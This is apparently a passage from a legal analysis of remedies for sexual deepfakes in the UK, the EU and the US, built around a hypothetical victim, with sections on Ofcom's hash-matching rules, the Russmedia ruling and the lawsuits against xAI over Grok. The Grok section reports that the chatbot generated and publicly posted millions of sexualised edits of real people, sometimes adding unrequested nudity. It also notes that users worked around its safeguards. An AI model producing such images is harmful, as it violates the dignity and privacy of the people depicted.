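In England and Wales, sharing an intimate image without consent is a crime under Section 66B of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The offence covers fake images that appear to show the person. The definition of an intimate image includes some pictures of people in underwear, which the American definition leaves out. Since 6 February 2026, it has also been a crime to create such a fake of an adult or ask someone else to (Digital Policy Alert, *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*).

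For hosts, it matters more that sharing is a "priority offence" under the Online Safety Act, as the law firm ZwillGen's *Intimate images* notes. CSAM and terrorist content are in the same class, and the UK government has said it wants intimate image abuse treated as severely as both.

Ofcom turns the Act's general duties into codes of practice. A host can meet a duty by following the code or by showing that its own approach works as well. In June 2025, Ofcom proposed hash matching for intimate images as part of a large package of measures. It brought this measure forward and confirmed it on 18 May 2026, citing the spread of generative AI among its reasons (Ofcom, *Statement*, 2026). The measure took effect on 30 September.

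It applies to services where users can share pictures or videos and where the risk of intimate image abuse is high, if they also:

- exist mainly to host pornography;
- have more than 700,000 monthly users in the UK; or
- store and share files.

The measure also applies to large services where the risk is only medium, and to large general search engines. A small image forum like the one in Marta's case might not be covered if it isn't mainly a pornography site. It would still have to meet the Act's general duties, but it would have no specific instruction to match hashes.

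Under Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), the covered services should check existing posts within a reasonable time and new ones before people in the UK can see them, or as soon as practicable afterwards. They should use perceptual hashing for pictures, but may use cryptographic hashes for videos if their list doesn't support perceptual ones. Ofcom wants them to use a list at least as good as StopNCII's. When a host finds an intimate image that isn't on its list, it should take reasonable steps to add it, so one successful complaint by Marta should block later copies.

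Nobody at StopNCII has seen the pictures, so the code also covers unverified hashes. A hash is "verified" if someone determined that the image was intimate image abuse before the hash joined the list. The first time a picture matches an unverified hash, the host should review it like any other suspected illegal post. After that, the host may remove matches automatically if it has enough confidence in its system, though human moderators should still check a suitable share of them.

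If Marta's own beach photo matches the hash of the fake, the moderator should leave the photo up. The moderator should not normally delete the fake's hash unless the photo's hash is exactly the same, because deleting it would let users post the fake again. A host must also review its matching threshold at least every six months and keep a written record of how it chose that threshold.

Only publicly shared content is covered, so the measure doesn't reach a fake that someone sends to Marta's brother in a private message.

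### The UK's 48-hour rule

Christina Trevanion, a presenter of the BBC programme *Bargain Hunt*, struggled to get sexual deepfakes of herself taken offline. She told a member of the House of Lords that it was "too late for me", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), and her account helped inspire an amendment requiring removal within 48 hours. The government then wrote its own version into the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), which has applied to hosts and search engines since 29 June 2026.

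Marta has to state in her report that the picture is an intimate image shared without consent and that she is the person shown or is acting for that person. She must declare that she is making the report in good faith and that it is true as far as she knows. She also has to give her contact details and enough information for the host to find the picture. She doesn't have to say who posted it.

The British rule is stronger than the American one in several ways. A host must remove content it identifies as "the same, or substantially the same", whereas the American duty covers only identical copies. Cropping Marta's picture and adding a caption should therefore not restart the 48-hour deadline. Search engines have the same deadline, so she can also ask Google to drop the picture from its results. If a host refuses her report, it must offer her a faster complaints procedure.

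The host can refuse if it considers that the picture isn't an intimate image shared without consent, or that the person reporting it is neither the subject nor someone acting for her. That gives lawful posts some protection. The UK government can add requirements for reports through regulations, and its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) says these might include particular evidence if people misuse the procedure.

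But the duty is to run proportionate systems "designed to" remove the pictures in time, so a host that misses one deadline has not necessarily broken the law. Marta can't sue it for damages under the Act. She can complain to Ofcom, but Ofcom looks at how well a service's systems work and doesn't decide individual complaints.

Managers also face personal criminal liability, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). Ofcom must first find a breach and order the company to take specific steps. The crime is failing to carry out that order without a reasonable excuse.

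### What Ofcom has done so far

On 9 September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had three weeks left to introduce hash matching or something equally effective. It opened an enforcement programme the same day, focused on pornography sites and messaging services. It can fine companies up to 10 percent of their worldwide revenue.

By 26 October, Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two adult services, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). It has not named them, presumably to avoid advertising them. Several of the 25 were introducing StopNCII's hash matching, and several others had blocked visitors from the UK.

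Ofcom's earlier campaign against CSAM had similar results. Ofcom reported in March that some services had installed detection tools and others had withdrawn. According to its *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026), Itai Tech, which ran a nudify site, blocked British IP addresses and paid its penalty. The bulletin also records the investigation of X over Grok.

Blocking access to the site from the UK helps Marta if the people she cares about are in Leeds. Her colleagues there won't come across the picture by accident, but anyone with a VPN or outside the UK, in Lyon for example, can still see it. The site continues to host the file and keeps its users in other countries. If a pornography site's operators ignore foreign courts, a UK block may be the most Ofcom can get, though that is more than Marta could get herself.

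In early December 2026, the rules stood as follows:

| UK rule | Does it cover fakes of adults? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent and remove priority illegal content | Yes | In force since March 2025 |
| Removal within 48 hours of a report | Yes | In force since 29 June 2026; Ofcom planned to consult on a code by the end of the year |
| Matching against known images | Yes, if publicly shared | In force since 30 September 2026 |
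| Detecting images that are on no list | No, only CSAM | Before Parliament; could take effect in February 2027 |
| Orders to use approved scanning software | No, only CSAM and terrorist content | Ofcom had not announced any approved software |

The last two rows show where the UK stops treating adult images like child abuse images. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026) describes further codes that the government put before Parliament on 16 November 2026. Ofcom now recommends that certain services use software to detect CSAM that is not already listed, and that services ban users who share it. For illegal content in general, it recommends only a proportionate policy on penalties. Someone who posts a fake of Marta might therefore keep an account that they would lose for posting a fake of a child.

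Ofcom left adult images out of the detection measure partly because it has "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for CSAM images, according to *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026). That is sensible, given the base rates and the problem of consent. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on using such tools against other harms. It also said it has no power to make companies scan images on people's phones, which some campaigners want because hosts can't read encrypted messages.

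### Why the United States doesn't order scanning

Ofcom's approach would raise a constitutional problem in the United States. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, so the police often need a warrant. It doesn't restrict a private company that checks its own servers. But if the government makes a company search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent. The scans would then count as warrantless searches, and a judge could exclude the evidence from a criminal trial.

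American CSAM prosecutions depend on this distinction, so the law requires hosts to report the material but not to search for it. Riana Pfefferkorn, a lawyer who has researched the reporting system, argues in *The Trump FTC’s War On Porn Just Ensured That Accused CSAM Offenders* (Techdirt, 2025) that the FTC has put those prosecutions at risk.

In September 2025, the FTC and Utah's consumer protection agency accused Aylo of hosting thousands of child abuse and nonconsensual images and videos while claiming to prohibit them. Aylo settled, agreeing to pay Utah $5 million, with another $10 million due if it breaks the agreement, and to make extensive changes to keep such material off its sites. A federal judge in Utah approved the order on 8 September.

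Pfefferkorn argues that if an order requires Aylo to monitor uploads, its scans are no longer voluntary. A man charged with uploading child abuse videos to Pornhub could then claim that the government had searched his files without a warrant, so she thinks the order could free some of the people it was meant to catch.

The risk is real, but she may overstate it. People who upload a video to Pornhub usually want strangers to watch it, so a court may decide that they have little privacy in it. The objection is much stronger for private messages and cloud storage. Prosecutors could also argue that Aylo has commercial reasons to keep this material off its sites. But the government can be responsible for a search it didn't compel. In 1989 the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that federal rules allowed railways to carry out but did not require.

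US courts disagree about what the police may do with a match from a voluntary scan. In 2020 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, upheld a conviction that began when Google matched two files to known child abuse images. A year later, the Ninth Circuit ruled against the government in a similar case because an investigator, without a warrant, had opened files that no Google employee had viewed. If the government ordered platforms to scan, defendants would have another argument.

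Excluding the evidence would harm Marta less, because it matters only if someone prosecutes the uploader. Hash matching would still block the picture even if a court refused to admit the match as evidence, and the rule on excluding evidence generally doesn't apply when one private person sues another. But a host would probably use the same kind of system for images of adults and children, so a law that compelled scanning to protect adults could damage cases about children, who have more to lose.

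Congress can avoid most of the problem by requiring hosts to act only after a victim's request, as it did in the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Searching for copies of one picture that Marta has reported is far narrower than checking every upload for anything unlawful. The Deepfake Liability Act would be harder to defend, because hosts would keep their immunity only if they took measures to prevent this abuse. A defendant could argue that the threat of losing immunity left the host no real choice.

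British courts don't face the same difficulty, because a judge can admit improperly obtained evidence if using it would not make the trial unfair. Ofcom can therefore press a host to scan public posts without putting later prosecutions at the same risk.

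## Russmedia: an EU court removes the hosting exemption

If Marta lives in Lyon, the Digital Services Act (DSA) protects the social network from liability until it knows about her picture. Since December 2025, however, a host in the EU can't always use that protection against data protection claims. The change came from a Romanian case about a false advertisement posted by an unidentified person.

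### The exemption, the notice and the monitoring ban

Article 6 of the DSA exempts any host, meaning a service that stores information at a user's request, from liability for illegal posts it doesn't know about. To be exempt from damages, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows of an illegal post, it must act "expeditiously" to remove it or block access to it to stay exempt. The EU enacted this rule in 2000 as Article 14 of the e-Commerce Directive and later moved it into the DSA almost unchanged.

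The exemption also depends on neutrality, as *When Hosting Becomes Doing* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) explains. It covers a host whose role is technical, automatic and passive, but not one that takes an active part in handling the material.

Marta can end the network's ignorance with a notice. Under Article 16 of the DSA, every host must offer an electronic form for this, and her notice should contain:

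- the reasons why she considers the picture illegal;
- its exact web address;
- her name and email address; and
- a statement that she believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete.

The notice gives the host knowledge only if a careful host could see from it, without detailed legal research, that the picture is illegal. Marta's notice should easily meet this test, because publishing a sexual deepfake without the person's consent has been a crime in France since 2024. The DSA sets no deadline in hours, but the host must tell her what it decided and how she can challenge the decision. The EU's data protection regulators advise hosts in their guidelines not to ask for personal details beyond those that Article 16 lists, according to Mondaq's *Layered approach needed for compliance*. The host must give the uploader reasons for the removal but may reveal who complained only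 where this is strictly necessary, which is much safer for Marta than X's handling of copyright notices.

Article 8 prohibits any general duty to monitor content or search actively for signs of illegal activity. A court can still order a host to stop or prevent a particular infringement. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) allowed national courts to order the removal of posts equivalent to one already found unlawful, provided the host doesn't have to assess each post for itself.

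Under these rules, a host that deletes Marta's picture an hour after her notice owes her nothing, even if the picture had been online for a week before she found it and strangers had copied it.

### The advertisement on Publi24

On 1 August 2018, someone placed an ad on Publi24.ro, a Romanian classifieds site that accepted anonymous ads. The ad falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her phone number and photographs taken from her social media accounts. The woman, whom the courts call X, complained to Russmedia Digital, the site's owner. Russmedia removed the ad less than an hour later, but other sites had already copied it, naming Publi24 as their source, and kept it online.

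X sued Russmedia. A court in Cluj ordered the company to pay her €7,000, but a higher court reversed the decision because Russmedia was merely a host and had acted quickly, according to the CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025). X appealed, and in 2023 the Cluj Court of Appeal asked the CJEU how the hosting exemption related to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The CJEU interprets EU law for national courts, which then decide the dispute.

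The answer depended on whether Russmedia was a controller or a processor under the GDPR. A controller decides, alone or with others, why and how to use personal data, and carries most of the legal duties. A processor only handles data on a controller's behalf. If Russmedia was a processor, the anonymous advertiser was responsible for almost everything that had happened to X.

In February 2025, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advised the judges on the case, took the view that a marketplace is only a processor of the data in its users' advertisements, so it doesn't have to check them systematically before publication, according to the CJEU's summary, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-492/23* (2025). He also thought it could keep the hosting exemption if its role stayed neutral and technical. Storesund adds in *Online marketplace*, a law firm's newsletter, that Szpunar did not require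 a processor to take measures against copying.

However, Szpunar considered the marketplace the controller of its registered advertisers' own data and said it must verify their identities. Under his approach, X would have had little chance of getting money from Russmedia but a better chance of finding out who else to sue.

### What the Court decided

On 2 December 2025, in *X v Russmedia Digital SRL, Inform Media Press SRL* (2025), the Grand Chamber of the CJEU treated Russmedia as a joint controller with the anonymous advertiser.

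The judges found that Russmedia published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, not just for its users. Its terms allowed it to copy, modify and distribute them, pass them to partners, and delete them without giving a valid reason. It also helped determine how they were published. A marketplace does this when it sets how long an advertisement runs, how it looks and which heading it appears under. The result was the same even though Russmedia didn't know that this advertisement was false and had no part in the advertiser's aim. Accepting anonymous advertisements had made it easier to publish someone's data without her consent.

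The GDPR prohibits using data about a person's sex life unless the person explicitly consents or one of a few other exceptions applies. The judges held that the advertisement contained such sensitive data, even though its claim that X offered sexual services was false.

This point matters most for synthetic images, because a host can't escape the stricter rules by showing that the picture is fake. Not every fake nude clearly concerns the person's sex life. A fake video of Marta having sex does, but a picture of her standing naked on a beach is less certain. The Court includes information that people can infer indirectly, so a pornographic caption or posting the picture on a pornography site would strengthen her case.

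Russmedia could not rely on the hosting exemption. The e-Commerce Directive excludes questions covered by data protection law, and the judges held that the directive's exemptions could not interfere with the GDPR. Russmedia had pointed to its quick removal of the advertisement, a condition of the exemption, but that did not excuse a breach of duties that applied before publication.

The exemption still protects Russmedia against claims not based on the GDPR. If Marta sued a similar site for defamation, the site could rely on the exemption until it knew about the picture, but it could not do so against a GDPR claim over the same picture. Loschelder (2026), a German law firm, expects the same result under the DSA, which also leaves the GDPR unaffected.

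### Duties before and after publication

A marketplace that knows, or should know, that users tend to post sensitive data must design its service to do three things before an advertisement goes online:

1. identify advertisements that contain sensitive data;
2. verify whether the advertiser is the person shown or described; and
3. refuse the advertisement if not, unless the advertiser proves that the person explicitly consented or another GDPR exception applies.

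The identity check follows from the need for consent. A woman who advertises her own sexual services may be giving explicit consent, but no one else can give it for her, and the site can't tell whether the ad is hers unless it knows who is posting. The judges also reasoned that joint controllers have to divide their duties, which they can't do if one is anonymous to the other. They also hoped that identification would weaken advertisers' sense of impunity.

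After publication, the site must try to prevent others from copying the advertisement, and must consider all available technical measures for doing so. It can limit automated downloads, for example, but it can't stop a visitor from taking a screenshot. The judges accepted that a copy on another site doesn't prove that the first site's measures were inadequate, and that the operator must be allowed to defend them. But if Russmedia itself had sent the advertisement to partner sites under contract, it would in principle be the sole controller of that transfer.

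### Money and the uploader's name

The GDPR lets Marta claim compensation from the host, which the DSA's notice procedure does not. She can sue in France for distress as well as financial loss. The host escapes liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. Where several controllers are responsible for the same damage, each is liable to the victim for all of it and can then recover the others' shares. Marta could therefore collect full compensation from the marketplace, which would have to find the anonymous uploader to recover any of it.

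Marta would have to prove actual harm, and awards under the GDPR are often small. The €7,000 that X briefly won compensated her for harm to her privacy and reputation as well as for misuse of her data, and it is far below the $150,000 that the American DEFIANCE Act would offer. Marta can also complain for free to the French data protection authority, which can order changes and impose fines, but the fines go to the state.

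The GDPR may also help Marta identify the uploader. A person can ask a controller for any available information about where it got her data. In 2022, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a tenant could in principle use this right to learn who had complained about him to his landlord. If the network is a controller of the fake, Marta could use it to ask for the account's details. The network would have to weigh the uploader's privacy rights, which should count for little here. It could disclose only the details it has recorded.

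### A fake nude on a marketplace, a forum and a social network

If someone used the fake image of Marta in an escort advertisement on a French marketplace, her case would be almost the same as X's in Russmedia. The site should have stopped the advertisement before anyone saw it.

The check is harder when the picture is synthetic. The advertiser may say that AI invented the woman, which would leave nobody to ask for consent. A moderator can't disprove this without searching for Marta's face. The safest rule for the site would be to refuse all realistic nude pictures unless the advertiser proves that they show the advertiser or someone who has consented. That would burden some honest users, but it is feasible for a site with paying advertisers. Since 2021 Mastercard has required banks to ensure that adult sites verify the people who upload and appear in their videos.

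It is less certain that the ruling covers an image forum. An operator who earns money from advertising around the posts and sorts them by category closely resembles Russmedia. A volunteer who runs a board without income could argue that the board publishes posts only on its users' behalf, since the Court relied heavily on Russmedia's commercial purposes. But if the board has a section for fakes, the operator can hardly deny knowing what people post there, and anonymous posting makes a breach more likely. The GDPR can apply to a forum abroad that offers its service to people in the EU, but an operator who ignores other courts can ignore this one too. A forum that complied would have to start collecting posters' names or close its section for fakes.

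Most of the argument concerns social networks. The law firm Reed Smith attributes the finding against Russmedia partly to its platform's design and partly to its terms of use. Social networks also rank and arrange posts to earn money. Facebook's terms give it a broad licence over users' photos, but only to provide its products, which might distinguish Facebook from Russmedia.

Cisse and O'Connell (2026), in *Does Russmedia mean indeterminate liability for online platforms*, accept that the ruling may depend on its unusual facts, but see little in its reasoning that would exclude ordinary posts on any platform. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, points out that a platform can be a controller of all personal data in users' posts, not only the sensitive kind. Woods (2025), a law professor, notes that some commentators question how far the ruling extends beyond its facts.

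The most detailed answer comes from Hamburg's data protection authority (Hamburgischer Beauftragter für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit), which supervises Facebook, Instagram and YouTube within Germany. Its *Praxisfolgen des Russmedia-Urteils* (2026) concludes that a network can be a controller if it spreads personal content in its own interest, but that the network's duties depend on who is posting.

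| Account on a social network | Before publication | After a report |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial or run by an organisation | Reasonable measures against unlawful sensitive data, which can include identity checks | Remove the post and act against recognisably identical ones |
| Private | Usually no screening and no general identity check | The same |

If a company used Marta's fake to advertise a nudifier, the network should have tried to stop the advertisement before it appeared, but it would usually have no duty to act on the same picture from a pseudonymous private user until she reported it. It would then also have to search for copies, which the Hamburg authority calls "notice and sweep". Hash matching could do most of the searching, but the duty probably does not cover a new fake in a different pose, because the network would have to assess it afresh.

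The Hamburg authority's main reason for the difference is freedom of expression. Filters that delay or block lawful posts would interfere with people's conversations on social networks. The authority also expects more from platforms where users typically post sensitive data, so a pornography site could face stricter duties than Facebook even for private accounts. This is a sensible compromise, but the judges wrote nothing about private accounts, and the authority's guidance doesn't bind them.

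### The conflict with the monitoring ban

A site has to examine every advertisement to find the ones that contain sensitive data, which looks like general monitoring. The judges answered this objection in two sentences. They held that the monitoring ban can't interfere with the GDPR and, without explaining why, that complying with the GDPR can't "be classified as such a general monitoring obligation" in any event.

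The duty may not count as general because it is limited to certain data and depends on the risk. That reasoning works for a classifieds site, where an escort section is easy to identify and an advertisement can wait an hour for approval, but it works badly for a social network. The GDPR also treats health, religion and political opinions as sensitive, so a post wishing a friend a quick recovery from flu contains sensitive data about someone other than the author. If a network had to find every such post and ask for proof of consent, it could not operate in its present form.

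Techdirt's *EU's Top Court Just Made It Literally Impossible* (2025) draws this conclusion for every website that hosts users' material. The criticism is fair if the duties apply literally to every host, but the judges required only "appropriate" measures, which courts must assess case by case. Lawyers disagree on how new the ruling is. Wilson Sonsini, an American law firm, considers that it departs from long-standing case law and introduces strict monitoring. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU's Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* finds no fundamentally new principles, because the Court had already defined controllers broadly and kept data protection separate from the hosting exemption. Both can be right, since the Court had not previously combined these ideas to require checks before publication.

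A law limited to synthetic sexual images would avoid much of this difficulty. Marta doesn't need the network to examine posts about flu, and a rule covering only realistic nude images would burden far fewer people.

### German law on anonymous use

German law requires online services to let people use them anonymously or under a pseudonym, as far as this is technically possible and reasonable. A marketplace that has to verify an advertiser's identity can't offer that person full anonymity.

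The conflict between the GDPR and the German statute is limited, because a company can know a user's identity without making it public. In 2022 the Federal Court of Justice ruled in favour of a Facebook user who wanted to appear under a pseudonym, but accepted that the company could ask for his real name when he registered. A marketplace could likewise verify an advertiser's identity and publish only a nickname. Where the two laws can't be reconciled, the GDPR prevails.

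The Hamburg authority rejects a general identity check on social networks. It cites *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), in which the CJEU required identification of people selling as a business but stressed the privacy of private users. A general check would also raise the same objections as South Korea's abandoned real-name rule. The authority suggests, though, that a platform that already knows its users' names may need fewer other precautions, because it has reduced the risk. That could give networks a reason to collect names even if no one orders them to.

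### Later rulings

Two CJEU judgments in 2026 narrowed the hosting exemption outside data protection law. On 16 June, in a case involving a pornography company and a driving app, the Court ruled that a host can lose the exemption if its algorithms determine which user information it broadcasts. On 16 July, the Court ruled that Google could not rely on the exemption for YouTube channels that Google had examined before agreeing to share revenue with them.

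Social networks use algorithms to decide which posts people see, so the June ruling could help Marta with ordinary French claims about her privacy and image, as well as GDPR claims. *Zombie Formalism in Luxembourg* (FitzGerald, 2026) describes the ruling as quietly dismantling Europe's equivalent of Section 230. The Electronic Frontier Foundation also objects, and Schmon (2026), in *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability*, warns of collateral damage to freedom of expression. Baneke and colleagues see a tension with the DSA, which requires the largest platforms to actively reduce risks on their services, while the exemption favors neutral hosts. The DSA protects hosts that look for illegal material voluntarily and in good faith, so a network shouldn't lose the exemption merely because it uses hash matching.

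Before Russmedia, German courts had already begun to require platforms to search for copies of reported content. In March 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt considered deepfake advertisements on Facebook in which the doctor and television presenter Eckart von Hirschhausen seemed to promote a weight-loss product. It held that once he had reported one video, Meta had to act against a nearly identical one without a second report. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had imposed similar duties on platforms only for trademarks and copyright.

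Germany's Federal Court of Justice now has a case about personal rights. Someone had circulated a picture of the Green politician Renate Künast with an invented quotation about Germans having to learn Turkish. Loschelder recounts that Meta deleted the post when she reported it but refused to prevent similar ones. Künast won in the lower courts, and in February 2025 the Federal Court of Justice suspended the case to wait for the Russmedia judgment (Etteldorf 2025, *Federal Supreme Court suspends proceedings on social networks’ liability for memes*).

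Even after the judgment, the German judges sent questions to the CJEU in late October 2026, Brenneke (2026) reports in *Löschung von Falschzitaten*. The answer could have far-reaching consequences for Meta, according to Nicolaus (2026) in *Künast-Klage gegen Meta*. It would also directly affect someone like Marta, who wants a network to find the copies she hasn't reported. The CJEU took 28 months to answer the Russmedia questions, and at that pace it would answer those in Künast's case in early 2029.

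## Grok: when the host also generates the image

In Marta's case, the creator made the picture with one company's tool, and the uploader posted it on another company's network. On X, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, can provide both the tool and the network. It owns X and runs Grok, a chatbot that makes and edits pictures and posts them from its own account. If Grok made the picture, the victim can sue a company that both generated and hosted it.

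### Eleven days in December and January

xAI released its image and video generator, Grok Imagine, on 4 August 2025 with a "spicy" mode for sexual content. A reporter who tried it that month asked for images of Taylor Swift, did not ask for nudity, and got topless videos. On 24 December xAI opened image editing on X to every user. Anyone could tag the @grok account under a stranger's photo and type an instruction, and the account would post the altered picture in public. Users began by asking for women in bikinis and moved on to transparent bikinis and sexual poses. This history comes from Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which a law firm filed for one of the women, so it is one side's account.

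Two organisations estimated how many sexualised pictures Grok posted:

| | The New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Nine days | 11 days |
| Pictures that Grok posted on X | More than 4.4 million | About 4.6 million |
| Share sexualised | At least 41 percent | About 65 percent |
| Number sexualised | 1.8 million | Just over 3 million |
| Who counts | Women | Women, men and children |

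The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 pictures posted between 29 December and 8 January. It used AI software to pick out the realistic sexualised ones and scaled up the result. The sample is large enough that chance alone would change the estimated total by only about 30,000. The software's mistakes matter more, and so does the definition of "sexualised", which included people in swimwear. The group's estimate of 23,000 sexualised pictures of children is based on only about 100 such pictures in the sample, so the true figure could easily be a fifth higher or lower. Neither count separates pictures of people who objected from pictures that users made of themselves.

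X restricted the feature twice. On 8 January it limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers, and other users who asked for a picture got a link to the subscription page. The next day, researchers estimated that Grok was still making 1,500 sexualised deepfakes an hour. On 15 January xAI announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people into revealing or sexual ones in some places. Berger Montague's lawyers accept that this limited the images in the United Kingdom but say it changed nothing in the United States.

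The TAKE IT DOWN Act did little for most of the people depicted, because its removal duty had not yet taken effect and it probably doesn't cover ordinary bikini pictures.

### Who provides a picture that a user requests and a model draws

A host loses Section 230's protection for a post that it helped to develop, so the user and xAI may both count as providers of the same image. The user clearly contributed to it, but a court has to decide whether xAI contributed enough to lose its immunity.

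The usual test comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a Ninth Circuit case about a site that matched people looking for shared housing. The site required users to disclose their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children by choosing from answers it had written. It then used those answers to decide which listings each person saw. Housing groups sued for discrimination. The court denied the site immunity for the questions, profiles and searches, but granted it for an open comment box where some users had written discriminatory statements unprompted.

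Chief Judge Kozinski explained that a site helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct". In his example, a site keeps its immunity if it corrects the spelling in a user's message, but loses it if it deletes "not" from a sentence saying that someone did not steal an artwork, because that edit makes the sentence libellous.

xAI can argue that Grok resembles the comment box. The user picks the victim, supplies her photo and types "remove her clothes", while the same software also restores old family photographs. On this view, everything unlawful about the picture comes from the user. An appeals court in Washington took a similar approach in *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019). Scam locksmiths had given Google false locations, and Google's software turned them into pins on a map. The court treated the pins as the scammers' information,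 because the software handled honest and dishonest businesses in the same way. xAI also forbids users to undress real people, whereas Roommates.com required its users to answer the questions.

The argument against immunity is that the user supplied only a lawful photo and a few words. xAI's software produced the naked body that makes the picture a violation, much as the editor in Kozinski's example made the sentence libellous, and the @grok account then published the picture. The locksmiths' pins, by contrast, only displayed an address that the scammers had invented. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, the members of Congress who wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that it does not cover generative AI, though judges interpret the text and not what legislators later say about it.

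The second argument seems to me the better reading of the statute, but it may not be equally strong for every image. xAI's position is weakest when the software adds nudity nobody requested, as in the Taylor Swift test, because the user then contributed almost nothing unlawful. Its position is stronger when a user types a detailed sexual instruction and works around the safeguards. A judge could also find that the user and xAI both contributed materially, and xAI would then have no immunity.

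A company that loses Section 230 immunity can still win the case. Four years after its first ruling, the Ninth Circuit found that Roommates.com had broken no housing law, because the fair housing rules did not apply to people choosing whom to live with. A victim of Grok would likewise have to show that xAI broke a law. Section 230 would still protect Marta's image forum if a stranger reposted the picture there.

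### Defective design, and why the user's name matters less

Many of the plaintiffs' lawyers treat Grok as an unsafe product. Under product liability law, a company that sells a product with a dangerous design can owe damages to the people the product injures, including bystanders. The claim concerns design decisions the company made before any user typed a prompt, so it depends less on the company's role as a publisher.

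The Ninth Circuit accepted that distinction in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Snapchat had a filter that displayed the user's speed, and two boys died in a crash after someone in the car opened it. Their parents argued that the filter encouraged reckless driving. The court held that Section 230 did not apply because Snap could have met its duty to design a safer product without changing anything users posted.

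Carrie Goldberg, who represented Matthew Herrick in a similar claim against Grindr that failed, now represents one of the women suing xAI. She has a better argument in this case because Grok can refuse to make an image before there is any post to remove.

To show that xAI could have designed Grok more safely, Berger Montague's lawyers list what they describe as standard precautions in the industry:

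- removing sexual images from the material that developers use to train the model;
- paying outside experts to attack the safeguards before release;
- blocking requests that are likely to produce a sexual deepfake;
- giving the model standing instructions not to make one; and
- checking each finished picture before the user sees it.

The lawyers also quote xAI's published standing instructions for Grok, under which it has "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless told otherwise. The instructions are useful evidence that xAI chose this default, but they are less conclusive than the lawyers suggest, because adult sexual content includes lawful pictures of people who don't exist.

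Marta could bring such a claim without knowing who typed the request. She would have to prove that Grok made the picture, that Grok's design was defective and that the defect harmed her. It is easy to prove that Grok made the picture if the @grok account posted it, but if she finds an unlabelled picture on a forum, she may never learn which tool produced it.

Product liability also has limits. It developed around physical injuries, and many states restrict claims for emotional harm alone. Courts disagree about whether software is a product, although a federal judge in Florida let a product claim over a chatbot go ahead in 2025. xAI will probably argue that the user, not the design, caused the harm. That defence is weaker when the misuse was foreseeable, and newspapers were reporting the misuse daily by early January.

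The user's absence can still reduce what Marta receives. Some states let a jury divide the blame among everyone responsible, including people who are not part of the lawsuit. Texas law lets a defendant name an unknown criminal as "John Doe" so that the jury can assign him a share. A company that the jury finds half or less to blame generally pays only its own share. If jurors put 60 percent of the blame on the user and 40 percent on xAI, Marta would collect 40 percent of her damages from xAI and would have to find the user to get the rest. The amount she collects can therefore depend on whether the court applies Texas law.

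### The lawsuits and where they stand

Since November 2024, X's terms have required users to sue in the federal court for northern Texas. Much of the first year of litigation has therefore been about where the cases should be heard.

Ashley St. Clair, an influencer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that X users had turned pictures from her profile into sexual images, and that some of the images she complained of showed her as a child. A federal judge denied her an emergency order and asked why the case should not go to Texas (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal*, 2026). xAI sued her in Texas for breaking its terms of service by suing in New York, which her lawyers called "jurisdictional bullying" (Law360, *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp*). Judge Reed O'Connor, who had dismissed the OnlyFans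 creator's suit against X, is presiding over the Texas case.

The New York judge transferred St. Clair's suit to Texas and in July refused to delay the transfer. By then St. Clair had asked the Second Circuit to intervene (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026)). In August xAI was still urging the Texas court to let its own suit against her proceed, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

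The class action that Berger Montague filed in California on 23 January has gone better for the plaintiffs. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes the four people now suing under pseudonyms. A woman in South Carolina posted a fully clothed photo on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had posted an altered version. A woman in Ohio found at least six altered images within two days. A man in New Jersey posted a shirtless photo and found two altered images. All three reported the images to X. The fourth plaintiff says her father used Grok to make sexual images of her as a child, and those never appeared on X.

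xAI wanted the plaintiffs to give their real names. On 30 July Judge Casey Pitts let them keep their pseudonyms, finding their fear of threats and retaliation reasonable (Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). For these images the ruling matters a good deal. A victim who has to sue under her own name tells everyone who searches for her that the pictures exist, while the users who requested them remain behind their account names.

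xAI also asked Pitts to send the case to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. Its lawyers said that the three X users had clicked "Got it" on a notice about the terms. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that the company had no screenshot of what each person saw, and that the New Jersey man had joined in 2009 under terms that did not bind him to later changes. In September Pitts refused both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Marta would have a simpler answer to the Texas clause if she had never had an X account, because she would have agreed to nothing.

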